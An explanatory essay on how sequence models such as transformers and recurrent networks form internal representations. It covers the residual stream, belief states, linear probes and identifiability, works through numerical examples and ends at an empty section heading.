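# Internal representations in sequence models: how they support prediction and what they reveal about behaviour

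## How a sequence model turns tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions

A sequence model is a computer program that receives a series of items in order, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and estimates which item comes next. Language models are the best-known kind. The program turns the items so far into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and computes its prediction from them. These vectors are the model's internal representations. People who examine them can often recover facts about the input that nobody labelled for the model, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

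Researchers study these vectors mainly to find out what training on prediction causes a model to represent, and whether people can read those representations reliably enough to understand why the model behaves as it does. Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can copy all the numbers in the vectors. Interpreting the numbers is harder, and it helps to know first where they come from.

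### Tokens and embeddings

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The one-step predictions also fix the probability of a whole text, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out with the chain rule:

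$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=P(t_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}P(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

The units $t_i$ are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while the German word *Trägheit* (inertia) splits into three.

The input "the cat sat on the" has five tokens. The model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding. Each row in the original 2017 transformer had 512 numbers, but this example uses two, and all its values are invented. The row for "the" is (0.5, 0.5). The first and fifth tokens are both "the", so the model starts with the same vector in both places, apart from some added information about position.

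A token's embedding alone is a poor basis for predicting the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a model with no layers, which converts a token to its embedding and the embedding straight into a prediction. Such a model can at best approximate how often each token follows another. It can learn that "Obama" often comes after "Barack", but after "the" it can only predict whatever usually follows "the", regardless of the earlier text.

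### What the layers add

A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, keeps one vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, put the usual number of blocks at 12 to 96 or more. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it.

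Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At any point in the network, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin show why a model needs this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a second version that ends in "wide" instead of "tired". The word "it" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, so a useful vector for "it" has to draw on words several places back. A model that reads from left to right also reaches "it" before "tired" or "wide", so the vector may need to carry some information about both the chicken and the road.

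An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), and divides by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$. A function called softmax, which the next subsection works through, turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the sum back to the width of the stream:

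$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad a_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j\Big)W_O$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it draws from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it carries over from them.

In the example, suppose one head at the final "the" gives weight one half to "sat", one half to "on" and almost none to the other words. After the output matrix is applied, "sat" contributes (1, 1) and "on" contributes (1, −1). The head adds half of each, or (1, 0) in total, so the stream at the last position goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5) and now includes information from earlier words.

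The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It computes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number. In the original transformer, $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. Following earlier work, Ferrando and colleagues describe the layer as a kind of memory. Each of its units, or neurons, has an input vector that detects a pattern and an output vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to the match. If a neuron has the input vector (1, −1) and the output vector (0.5, 0.5), the dot product of its input vector with the stream's current vector, (1.5, 0.5), is 1, so it adds (0.5, 0.5). For a second neuron with the input vector (−1, 0), the dot product is −1.5, which $g$ sets to zero, so that neuron adds nothing. The stream becomes (2, 1).

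A real transformer repeats both steps dozens of times, with many heads and thousands of neurons per layer, and rescales the vector before each step. In this example, (2, 1) is the final activation.

### From the final vector to probabilities

The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final activation. If the final activation is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words, "mat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and "ran" at (−1, 0), the logits are 2, 1 and −2. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three, here 10.24, so the final values are positive and sum to one.

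| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| ran | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 4.33 |

Because the stream is a sum and the dot product is linear, each logit is a sum of direct contributions from the model's components. Ferrando and colleagues write the whole forward pass this way. The logit of 2 for "mat" consists of 0.5 from the embedding, 1 from the attention head and 0.5 from the feed-forward layer, so half of it came from earlier in the sentence. This breakdown covers only direct effects. The neuron that contributed 0.5 responded to a vector that the attention head had already changed, and without the head the neuron's dot product would have been zero.

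### How training shapes the vectors

All the matrices above start with random values. Training adjusts these values by having the model predict how a text continues when the continuation is already known. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake.

The loss, or penalty for a prediction, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.33 if the text continues with "mat" and 4.33 if it continues with "ran". By the chain rule, minimising the total loss over a body of text is the same as maximising the probability the model gives to that text.

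Calculus then gives the direction in which to adjust every number. For the final activation, the gradient of the loss is the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by each token's probability, minus the unembedding vector of the token that came next. If that token was "mat", the gradient is (−0.29, 0.27). Subtracting this from the activation would move it from (2, 1) to about (2.29, 0.73) and raise the probability of "mat" from 0.72 to 0.82. Because the model computes the activation afresh for each input, training has to change the weights that produce it. It passes the gradient back through the feed-forward layer, the attention head and the embeddings, and adjusts their weights slightly so that similar inputs produce a better activation.

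Training shapes the internal vectors only to improve the model's predictions, without specifying what any number in the stream should represent. The loss at the fifth token depends on what the head retrieved from "sat" and "on", so training shapes the vectors at those positions to help predict later words as well as the next one.

Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can pick up from learning to predict text. A model that learns to complete "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little arithmetic, and one that completes "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned a fact about literature. Repeated exposure to "The professor said that he" may also teach it to associate professors with men, because training reduces the loss by fitting whatever regularities the text contains.

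Next-token prediction on raw text is only the first stage of training for the models people use today. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token training on a collection of instructions and responses. They then train the model to produce answers that human or machine raters preferred to others. Finally, they reward it for correct results on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. A representation found in a finished chat model may therefore come from a later stage, although the first stage accounts for most of the text the model processed.

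### Recurrent networks and Elman's word classes

Before transformers, the usual sequence model was the recurrent network, which compresses the entire past into one vector. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described a simple version. At each step the network combines the current input $x_t$ with a copy of its own hidden vector from the step before:

$$h_t=f(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1})$$

A recurrent network computes its prediction from the hidden vector $h_t$ alone. Information from the first word that matters at the hundredth must be preserved through ninety-nine updates of this vector, whereas a transformer can still use the vector at the first position directly. This bottleneck is a practical weakness, but it also makes recurrent networks convenient for studying what prediction requires, because the hidden vector contains everything about the past that the network can use.

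In one preliminary exercise, Elman trained a network on a stream of 3,000 bits in groups of three. The first two bits of each group were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error dropped at every third bit and stayed high elsewhere, which is the best possible result because the other bits were random. The second bit alone doesn't help predict the third, so the network had to keep the first bit in its hidden vector. Elman preferred prediction as a training task because a network can learn to reproduce its current input without any sensitivity to order.

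Elman's best-known simulation used words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from 29 nouns and verbs, following templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun". Elman gave each word an arbitrary 31-bit code with a single bit switched on, so the codes were all equally different from one another and carried no information about a word's class or meaning. He joined the sentences without breaks and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word, in six passes through the text.

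The network's error was 0.88 when its output was compared with the word that actually came next, not much better than the 1.0 that an output of all zeros would have scored. Several words can usually follow the same beginning, so nobody could have predicted the right one every time. The error was only 0.053 when the output was compared with how frequently each word followed the same beginning in the training text.

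Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through again and saved the hidden vector at every word. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs formed one large cluster and nouns another. Within the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. Food and breakable objects also formed their own groups. Next he replaced "man" throughout a fresh set of sentences with "zog", a word that was not in the training text. Without further training, "zog" occupied the same position relative to the other words as "man" had.

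This is the classic demonstration that word classes can emerge from prediction alone, but readers often skip a footnote in which Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out that the averaging is dangerous. A hidden vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow similar words, so their averages would resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. The remedy given there is to cluster individual occurrences instead. The objection also applies to the "zog" test, because it uses the same averages and because a network with no training on the new code can place the word only by its surroundings.

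Averaging played no part in the low error of 0.053. The output units receive input only from the hidden units, so any difference between two forecasts must already exist in the hidden vector. That vector therefore had to encode whatever in the context changes the odds of the next word, which in this small language is mostly the classes of the recent words. Elman added that the network has no access to what the classes mean. "Animate" is a reader's name for a group of words that appear in similar contexts.

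Other early experiments found more than word classes. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's design on strings from a small artificial grammar with a finite number of states. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly, and its hidden vectors encoded information about the whole path through the grammar so far, to the extent that the path mattered for prediction. Elman studied sentences with nested relative clauses in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* and found grammatical relations in the hidden vectors. At each point, an ideal predictor would hold the probability distribution over the hidden states of the data's source given the tokens so far, which later theory calls the belief state.

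### Activations, features and directions

An activation is the vector, such as (2, 1), that a model holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. It counts as a representation when someone treats it, or part of it, as carrying information about something. Ferrando and colleagues use the two words interchangeably, as do Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. This causes little confusion unless the question is whether a particular activation represents anything.

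Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that people can interpret and that the activations encode. For the token "dog", a model may have features such as "animal" or "has four legs". The definition excludes properties that help prediction but have no name in a human language, and training does not favour properties with names.

Features often correspond to directions. A direction is an arrow in the space of possible activations, and an activation's dot product with it measures how far the activation lies that way. In the example, the direction (1, −1) could be labelled "mat rather than dog". Its dot product with (2, 1) is 1, which is the difference between the two logits, so the model gives "mat" $e^1$, or about 2.7, times the probability of "dog".

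Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A quarter turn takes the final activation to (−1, 2) and the three unembedding vectors to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The logits are still 2, 1 and −2, though the first coordinate now has nothing to do with "mat". Asking what the 300th number of an activation means is therefore usually the wrong approach. Neurons inside the feed-forward layer are a partial exception, because the function $g$ acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. In large models, features also appear to outnumber dimensions and share them in slightly overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition.

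### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if some readout can recover it from an activation. The readout is often a probe, a small model that researchers train to recover the property. The model uses a property if changing the property's representation changes the model's output.

Information can be decodable from a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it to make predictions. Similarly, anyone can read a letter's postmark to see where it was posted, but smudging the postmark doesn't change where the letter is delivered. Changing the house number does, because the mail carrier uses the address.

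The same thing can happen in the worked example. We can add a third number to the final activation, 5 if the sentence comes from a children's book and 0 otherwise, and put 0 in the third place of every unembedding vector. An observer can then tell the genre with perfect accuracy from an activation such as (2, 1, 5). But the logits are 2, 1 and −2 whatever the third number is, so setting it to zero changes no probability.

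Such leftovers should be common in real transformers, because information stays in the residual stream until a layer removes it, and training puts little pressure on layers to remove information that does no harm. Rai and colleagues therefore distinguish the study of features, which shows what the activations encode, from the further study of the pathways between features, which is needed to find out how the model uses them.

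Whether a property is decodable depends on the readout, and a linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly but still uses. Whether a property is unused depends on which predictions are checked. The genre number doesn't affect the prediction of the word after "the", but if it were present in a lower layer, an attention head twenty tokens later could read it and change the prediction there. An experimenter who deleted it and checked only the next word would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

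## Theory: what a good predictor has to represent

Elman's network kept information about earlier words because doing so reduced its prediction error. Before training a network, we can use probability theory to work out which information about the past a predictor needs. The answer depends only on the source of the data, so it applies to any predictor, including a person.

### Sufficient statistics and belief states

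A statistic of the past is anything one can compute from the tokens so far, such as their number or the last one. It is a sufficient statistic for predicting the future if it gives the same odds as the full past for every possible continuation:

$$P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})=P(\text{future}\mid s(\text{past}))$$

The full past is always sufficient for prediction, because it leaves nothing out, but a much shorter summary usually is too. If each word of a text depended only on the word before it, a predictor would need only the last word.

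Suppose the data come from a hidden Markov model, a machine with a set of internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, so past tokens help the observer predict future ones only through what they imply about the current state. The observer's belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Beliefs in Feedback* that it is a sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future, because it contains everything the past tokens imply about the current state.

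Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for revising a belief when a token $x$ arrives:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

This update applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. Here $\eta$ is the current belief, a row with one probability for each hidden state, and $\eta'$ is the new belief. $T^{(x)}$ is a square table for token $x$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The product $\eta T^{(x)}$ lists, for each state, the probability that the machine emitted $x$ and ended up there. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator adds these probabilities to give the total probability of $x$ under the old belief. Dividing by this total makes the new belief sum to one.

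### The Zero-One-Random process

Shai and colleagues illustrate the rule with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states. $S_0$ always emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, $S_1$ always emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, and $S_R$ emits either bit with probability 1/2 and moves back to $S_0$. With the states in that order, the tables are

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

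An observer who joins at an unknown moment starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is a 1, multiplying by $T^{(1)}$ gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, the same steps with $T^{(0)}$ give (1/3, 1/3, 0) and then (1/2, 1/2, 0). Either the 1 was the fixed 1 and the 0 was the random bit, or the 1 was the random bit and the 0 was the fixed 0. The two explanations are equally likely. Only the fixed pair can produce the context "01", so a random bit must come next.

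| Context | Belief over ($S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after next is 1 | Forecast if a 0 arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, with probability 2/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1, for certain |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0, for certain |

All three contexts give the same odds for the next token. A predictor that kept only those odds could not distinguish the contexts, and its predictions would be worse one step later. After "100" the next token must be 1, and after "010" it must be 0. A predictor that had merged "10" with "01" could do no better than an even split there, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on a token it could have predicted with no loss. So a model that scores well on every next token in a sequence needs information about the whole future at each step, although it is trained to predict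 only one token at a time.

Computational mechanics, which grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems, leads to the same conclusion without assuming a particular machine. It groups two pasts into one class, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for all continuations. Causal states are the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information. The theory also resolves an ambiguity about which model's states a belief refers to, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest such model.

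Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a related notion called the predictive state representation. It describes a situation by the probabilities of a chosen set of future observations, given the agent's actions, instead of by hidden states. The Zero-One-Random process involves no actions, and two such probabilities contain the same information as the belief over its hidden states. If $a$ is the chance that the next token is 1 and $b$ the chance that the token after next is 1, then the probability of $S_1$ is $\tfrac23(2a+b-1)$, the probability of $S_0$ is $b$ minus half the probability of $S_1$, and $S_R$ has the remaining probability.

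Predicting a process can take far more states than generating it. The Zero-One-Random machine has three states, but an observer can hold seven different beliefs about which state it is in. Four of these are uncertain, and the observer always knows the state after at most three tokens. Elman's stream of bits in groups of three can be generated with five states, but Shai and colleagues count 36 distinct beliefs for it. Some other three-state machines lead to infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal when plotted, and small transformers trained on data from such machines reproduce the fractal in their activations.

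### Why a readout might be linear

Sufficiency concerns what information a predictor holds, not how it stores that information. A network could transform its belief in any reversible way and still predict perfectly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the five-state process perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. If trained networks hold beliefs and other properties in a form that a linear probe can read, something other than the need for information must explain why.

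The unembedding is part of the reason. The log odds between two tokens, such as "mat" and "dog" in the earlier example, equal the dot product of the final activation with the difference between their unembedding vectors. Any property that determines the odds between two possible next tokens is therefore linear in the final activation. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, or to properties that matter only for later tokens.

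The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether it concerns a man or a woman, as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings of "linear representation" in use. In the first, a concept is a shared direction, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept, ideally without changing anything else.

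Park and colleagues proved that these meanings are connected, although through two different vectors. Write $\lambda$ for the final activation and $\bar\gamma$ for the direction that the differences between unembedding vectors share. If there is such a direction for gender, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=\alpha\,\lambda^\top\bar\gamma$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair of words. The direction $\bar\gamma$ acts as a probe. It may even be better than a trained probe, because a probe trained on French texts that are mostly about men would pick up some French along with gender. The vector for steering is another one, $\bar\lambda$. Its dot product with the gender direction is positive, and its dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender is zero. Adding it to the activation raises the odds of "queen" over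 "king" and leaves the odds of "king" over the French "roi" unchanged.

The two vectors differ because training does not fix the geometry of the space. In the earlier example, the final activation was (2, 1) and the unembedding vectors were (1, 0) for "mat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "ran". If we double the first number of every unembedding vector and halve the first number of the activation, the activation becomes (1, 1), the unembedding vectors become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 0), and the logits are still 2, 1 and −2. But "mat minus dog" and "dog minus ran" were at right angles before the change, and the cosine of the angle between them is now 0.6. The loss is the same in both versions, so it is no evidence that either angle is meaningful.

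Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each of which must specify which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. If a matrix $A$ transforms all activations, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. The two have the same length and are stored in the same way, but equating them requires choosing a geometry. The problem is worse inside an attention head, where one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing any attention score. The angle between two queries therefore depends on the particular weights and is not determined by the function the model computes.

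To fix this, Park and colleagues chose a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They estimated it from the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary, assuming that knowing one such concept in a random word reveals little about another, and found linear representations of various concepts in the language model LLaMA-2. A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the idea to properties without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It represents categories as polytopes, flat-sided shapes with vectors at their corners, and estimates representations for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere,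 even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. If so, finding them is weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts in this way. The objection does not affect the algebra that connects probes with steering.

### How training might produce linear structure

None of this explains why "queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified world in which each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves the gender open, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

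Consider only contexts $d$ that leave gender open, and suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts. The log-odds of female against male then equal the same constant $k$ in all of them. If a model has learned these odds for every pair of words that differ only in gender, its activations $f$ and unembedding vectors $g$ satisfy

$$f(d)^\top\big(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})\big)=k=f(d)^\top\big(g(\text{woman})-g(\text{man})\big)$$

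for every such context. The two differences have the same dot product with each of these activations, so they can differ only in directions that the activations never use. Linear structure follows from the odds alone.

Concepts in real text are seldom independent, and Jiang and colleagues accept that requiring independence is too strict for language. They added an argument about gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. In a context that determines gender, words of the wrong gender have probability zero. Softmax probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the activations stay fixed, the difference vectors for all gender pairs turn towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. If the activations change too, starting from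 vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, they line up with the same direction. The proofs cover a small part of the training problem with a simplified loss, and it is a conjecture that they extend to a whole language model.

Jiang and colleagues found a strong effect in simulations. They trained models on random networks of three to seven concepts and measured the cosine similarity between the difference vectors for each concept, where 1 means perfectly parallel. The averages were 0.97 to 1.00 among unembedding vectors and 0.97 to 0.99 between unembedding vectors and activations. The alignment persisted with a different optimiser and with incomplete sets of contexts, and remained reasonably clear with fewer dimensions than concepts. In LLaMA-2, they compared the directions separating sentences in two languages with the directions separating pairs of words in those languages.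 The French–Spanish direction in the activations aligned better with the matching word directions than with unrelated ones, but far less closely than in the simulations. They attribute the weaker alignment partly to the complexity of language and partly to concepts that may need more than one dimension. Circular representations of weekdays are evidence that some concepts do.

This work also suggests why ordinary angles often seem meaningful in practice, even though the loss does not depend on them. Gradient descent from a random start reaches some stretched versions of a model more often than others. If that is right, linear structure is partly a product of the training method, and prediction alone would not guarantee it.

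### The table of histories and futures

The belief update has a linear form. The probability of a continuation $x_1,\dots,x_k$ is $\eta T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_k)}\mathbf{1}$, which is the dot product of the belief with a vector that depends only on the continuation. A table of these probabilities would have a row for every possible history and a column for every possible future, with each cell giving the probability of that future after that history. For the Zero-One-Random process, every row is a weighted sum of three basic rows, one for each hidden state. The table's rank is the smallest number of basic rows that suffices. If the rank is low, a short list of weights summarises everything about a history that matters for predicting what can follow.

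*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) looks for a similar low-rank structure in real language models. Its table contains logits instead of probabilities. Each row is a history, each column is a future text paired with a candidate token, and each cell holds the model's logit for that token after the history and future text. If the future text is empty, the architecture limits the rank, because each logit is a dot product with an activation of fixed length, but it sets no such limit for longer futures.

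Researchers built a table from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures taken from Wikipedia text, keeping the logits of the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The table's singular values, which measure how much each successive basic row contributes, fell as a power of their rank. The exponent was about 0.54 for OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and it barely changed as the samples grew. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of basic rows can reach any given accuracy however large the table grows. Below 0.5, the number has to grow with the table. An untrained model in the same family had an exponent of about 0.37, so the structure comes from training, and most of it appeared early in training.

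An exponent so close to the threshold is a weak guarantee. Even if the power law held exactly for an unlimited table, capturing nine tenths of the sum of squared entries would take more than $10^{13}$ basic rows. Golowich and colleagues ran a more informative test on generated text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other histories, then generated its continuation by running the model only on those histories. At each step they appended the text generated so far to each history and combined the resulting logits with the same weights. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own predictions, which is zero when two distributions agree. Over 15 tokens with OLMo-1b, the error totalled 2.85, compared with 6.46 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The total was 4.95 even when the other histories consisted of shuffled, meaningless tokens.

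Weights fitted only to the immediate next token did well on that token but badly on later ones, with a total of 10.79. In a real language model, as in the Zero-One-Random table, a summary that is good enough for predicting the next token can be inadequate for predicting the ones after it.

Golowich and colleagues also proved that a model has an exact rank of $d$ or less if and only if a simple recurrent system with a hidden vector of length $d$ can reproduce its outputs. In that system, each token multiplies the hidden vector by its own matrix, much as a token's table multiplies the belief, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities. This finding concerns the model's outputs, so although a compact summary of each history exists, a transformer may never compute it as a vector in any one place.

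### When two models must agree

If prediction requires certain information, two models that predict equally well might be expected to have similar representations. A theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, makes this precise for final activations. Let $g_0(y)$ be the unembedding vector of token $y$ minus that of a fixed reference token, so that $f(x)^\top g_0(y)$ is the log-odds between the two tokens after context $x$. If a second model, marked with a tilde, gives the same probabilities in all contexts, then

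$$f(x)^\top g_0(y)=\tilde f(x)^\top\tilde g_0(y)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y$$

Suppose both models' activations have $d$ numbers. Choose $d$ tokens whose vectors $g_0(y)$ are linearly independent. Let $G$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns, and let $\tilde G$ be the second model's matrix for the same tokens. Then $G^\top f(x)=\tilde G^\top\tilde f(x)$, and multiplying by the inverse of $G^\top$ gives $f(x)=M\tilde f(x)$, with the same matrix $M$ for all contexts. The differences between the model's unembedding vectors must span all $d$ dimensions for $G$ to have an inverse, and its activations must also span them to guarantee that $M$ has one. Roeder and colleagues also found that representations came closer to this linear relationship as they increased the models' capacity and the amount of data.

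*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirements of equal length and sufficient variety. Without them, the parts of two models' activations that contribute to the logits are still linearly related if the models have the same outputs, but the other parts are unconstrained. For example, another model with the same outputs could omit the unused genre number in the earlier activation (2, 1, 5) or encode it nonlinearly.

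Their result also offers another way to understand parallel word differences. Within the part of the space that affects predictions, "easy" minus "easiest" is parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the first pair are the same constant multiple of the log-odds of the second in every context. This parallelism is a regularity in the predicted probabilities, so every model with the same probabilities shares it. Marconato and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several kinds of linear property each hold in all such models or in none. The theorem would apply equally to strings of gibberish, so it doesn't explain why language has these regularities.

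Two separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution. Marconato and colleagues list further obstacles. A fixed activation length limits which distributions a model can express, softmax gives some probability to sequences that never occur, and the theorem assumes a shared vocabulary. The theorem also covers only the final activation.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues made an empirical claim that goes well beyond this. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image models and language models, because all of them are fitted to data from the same world. They compared models by checking whether inputs that are close neighbours in one model are also close neighbours in another. Identifiability can't explain this convergence, because an image model and a language model share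 neither inputs nor outputs. It doesn't predict matching neighbours even for two language models with identical outputs, because their representations can still differ by a linear map, which can stretch one axis and change which points are closest. That agreement would have to come from something else, such as similar training methods. Yao and colleagues' warning also applies here, because a similarity measure that depends on distances tests a stronger claim than one that ignores them.

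Golowich and colleagues used their tables to compare several pairs of language models without having to choose an internal geometry. They compared which weighted sums of histories cancel out across all futures, and found that these relationships overlap considerably, though not completely. This is evidence that the models share some structure in what they predict.

### Where the statistic could be

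The account of belief states so far describes an optimal predictor, and no trained language model is optimal. Shai and colleagues leave open how the representation would differ in a model that falls short of this. They expect the full belief state for natural language, or even for a board game, to have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network would then have to compress it, and the theory does not yet determine what the network would discard. A hidden Markov model can describe any source of tokens if it is allowed infinitely many states, but then nobody can calculate the beliefs to compare with the activations.

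What a model must store also depends on its architecture. An optimal recurrent network must hold a sufficient statistic in its hidden vector, because that vector is its only record of the past. A transformer can recompute the belief from earlier positions when needed. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that a transformer holds the information at each position, across all its layers taken together. The final layer in particular may lack it. The final activation at a given position serves only to predict the next token, so an optimal transformer could give "10" and "01" the same final activation and distinguish them in earlier layers.

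A predictor can also store the same statistic in different forms. Suppose the data come from two independent machines, each with two hidden states. An observer can record the probabilities of all four joint states, or just the probability that each machine is in its first state, say 0.7 and 0.2. Because the machines are independent, these two numbers determine the whole joint belief. For example, the probability that both machines are in their first states is the product, 0.14. A linear probe computes weighted sums, not products, so it could fail to recover the joint belief from a network that stores only the two separate probabilities.

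The difference in size grows quickly with the number of machines. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) calculates that five machines with three states each need 242 dimensions in the joint form and 10 in the separate form. Both forms are lossless if the machines' states remain independent given the tokens. If seeing a token makes the states depend on each other, the separate form loses those dependencies and predicts less well. When both forms are lossless, both are sufficient for prediction, so only experiments can show which one training produces.

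## Experiments with models trained on small random processes

A trained network might predict well without representing belief states. To check, researchers build the source of the data themselves. They choose a small hidden Markov model, generate sequences from it and train a small transformer to predict the next token. The transformer receives only the tokens. The researchers know the machine, so they can apply the belief update rule and compute the exact belief for every context. They then run the contexts through the trained model, copy the activation $a_i$ for each one, and look for the linear map that best turns activations into beliefs $b_i$:

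$$\min_{W,c}\sum_i\lVert b_i-(Wa_i+c)\rVert^2$$

This map is a linear probe whose target comes from probability theory instead of human labels. If its error is small, the beliefs can be decoded from the activations.

### A fractal in the residual stream

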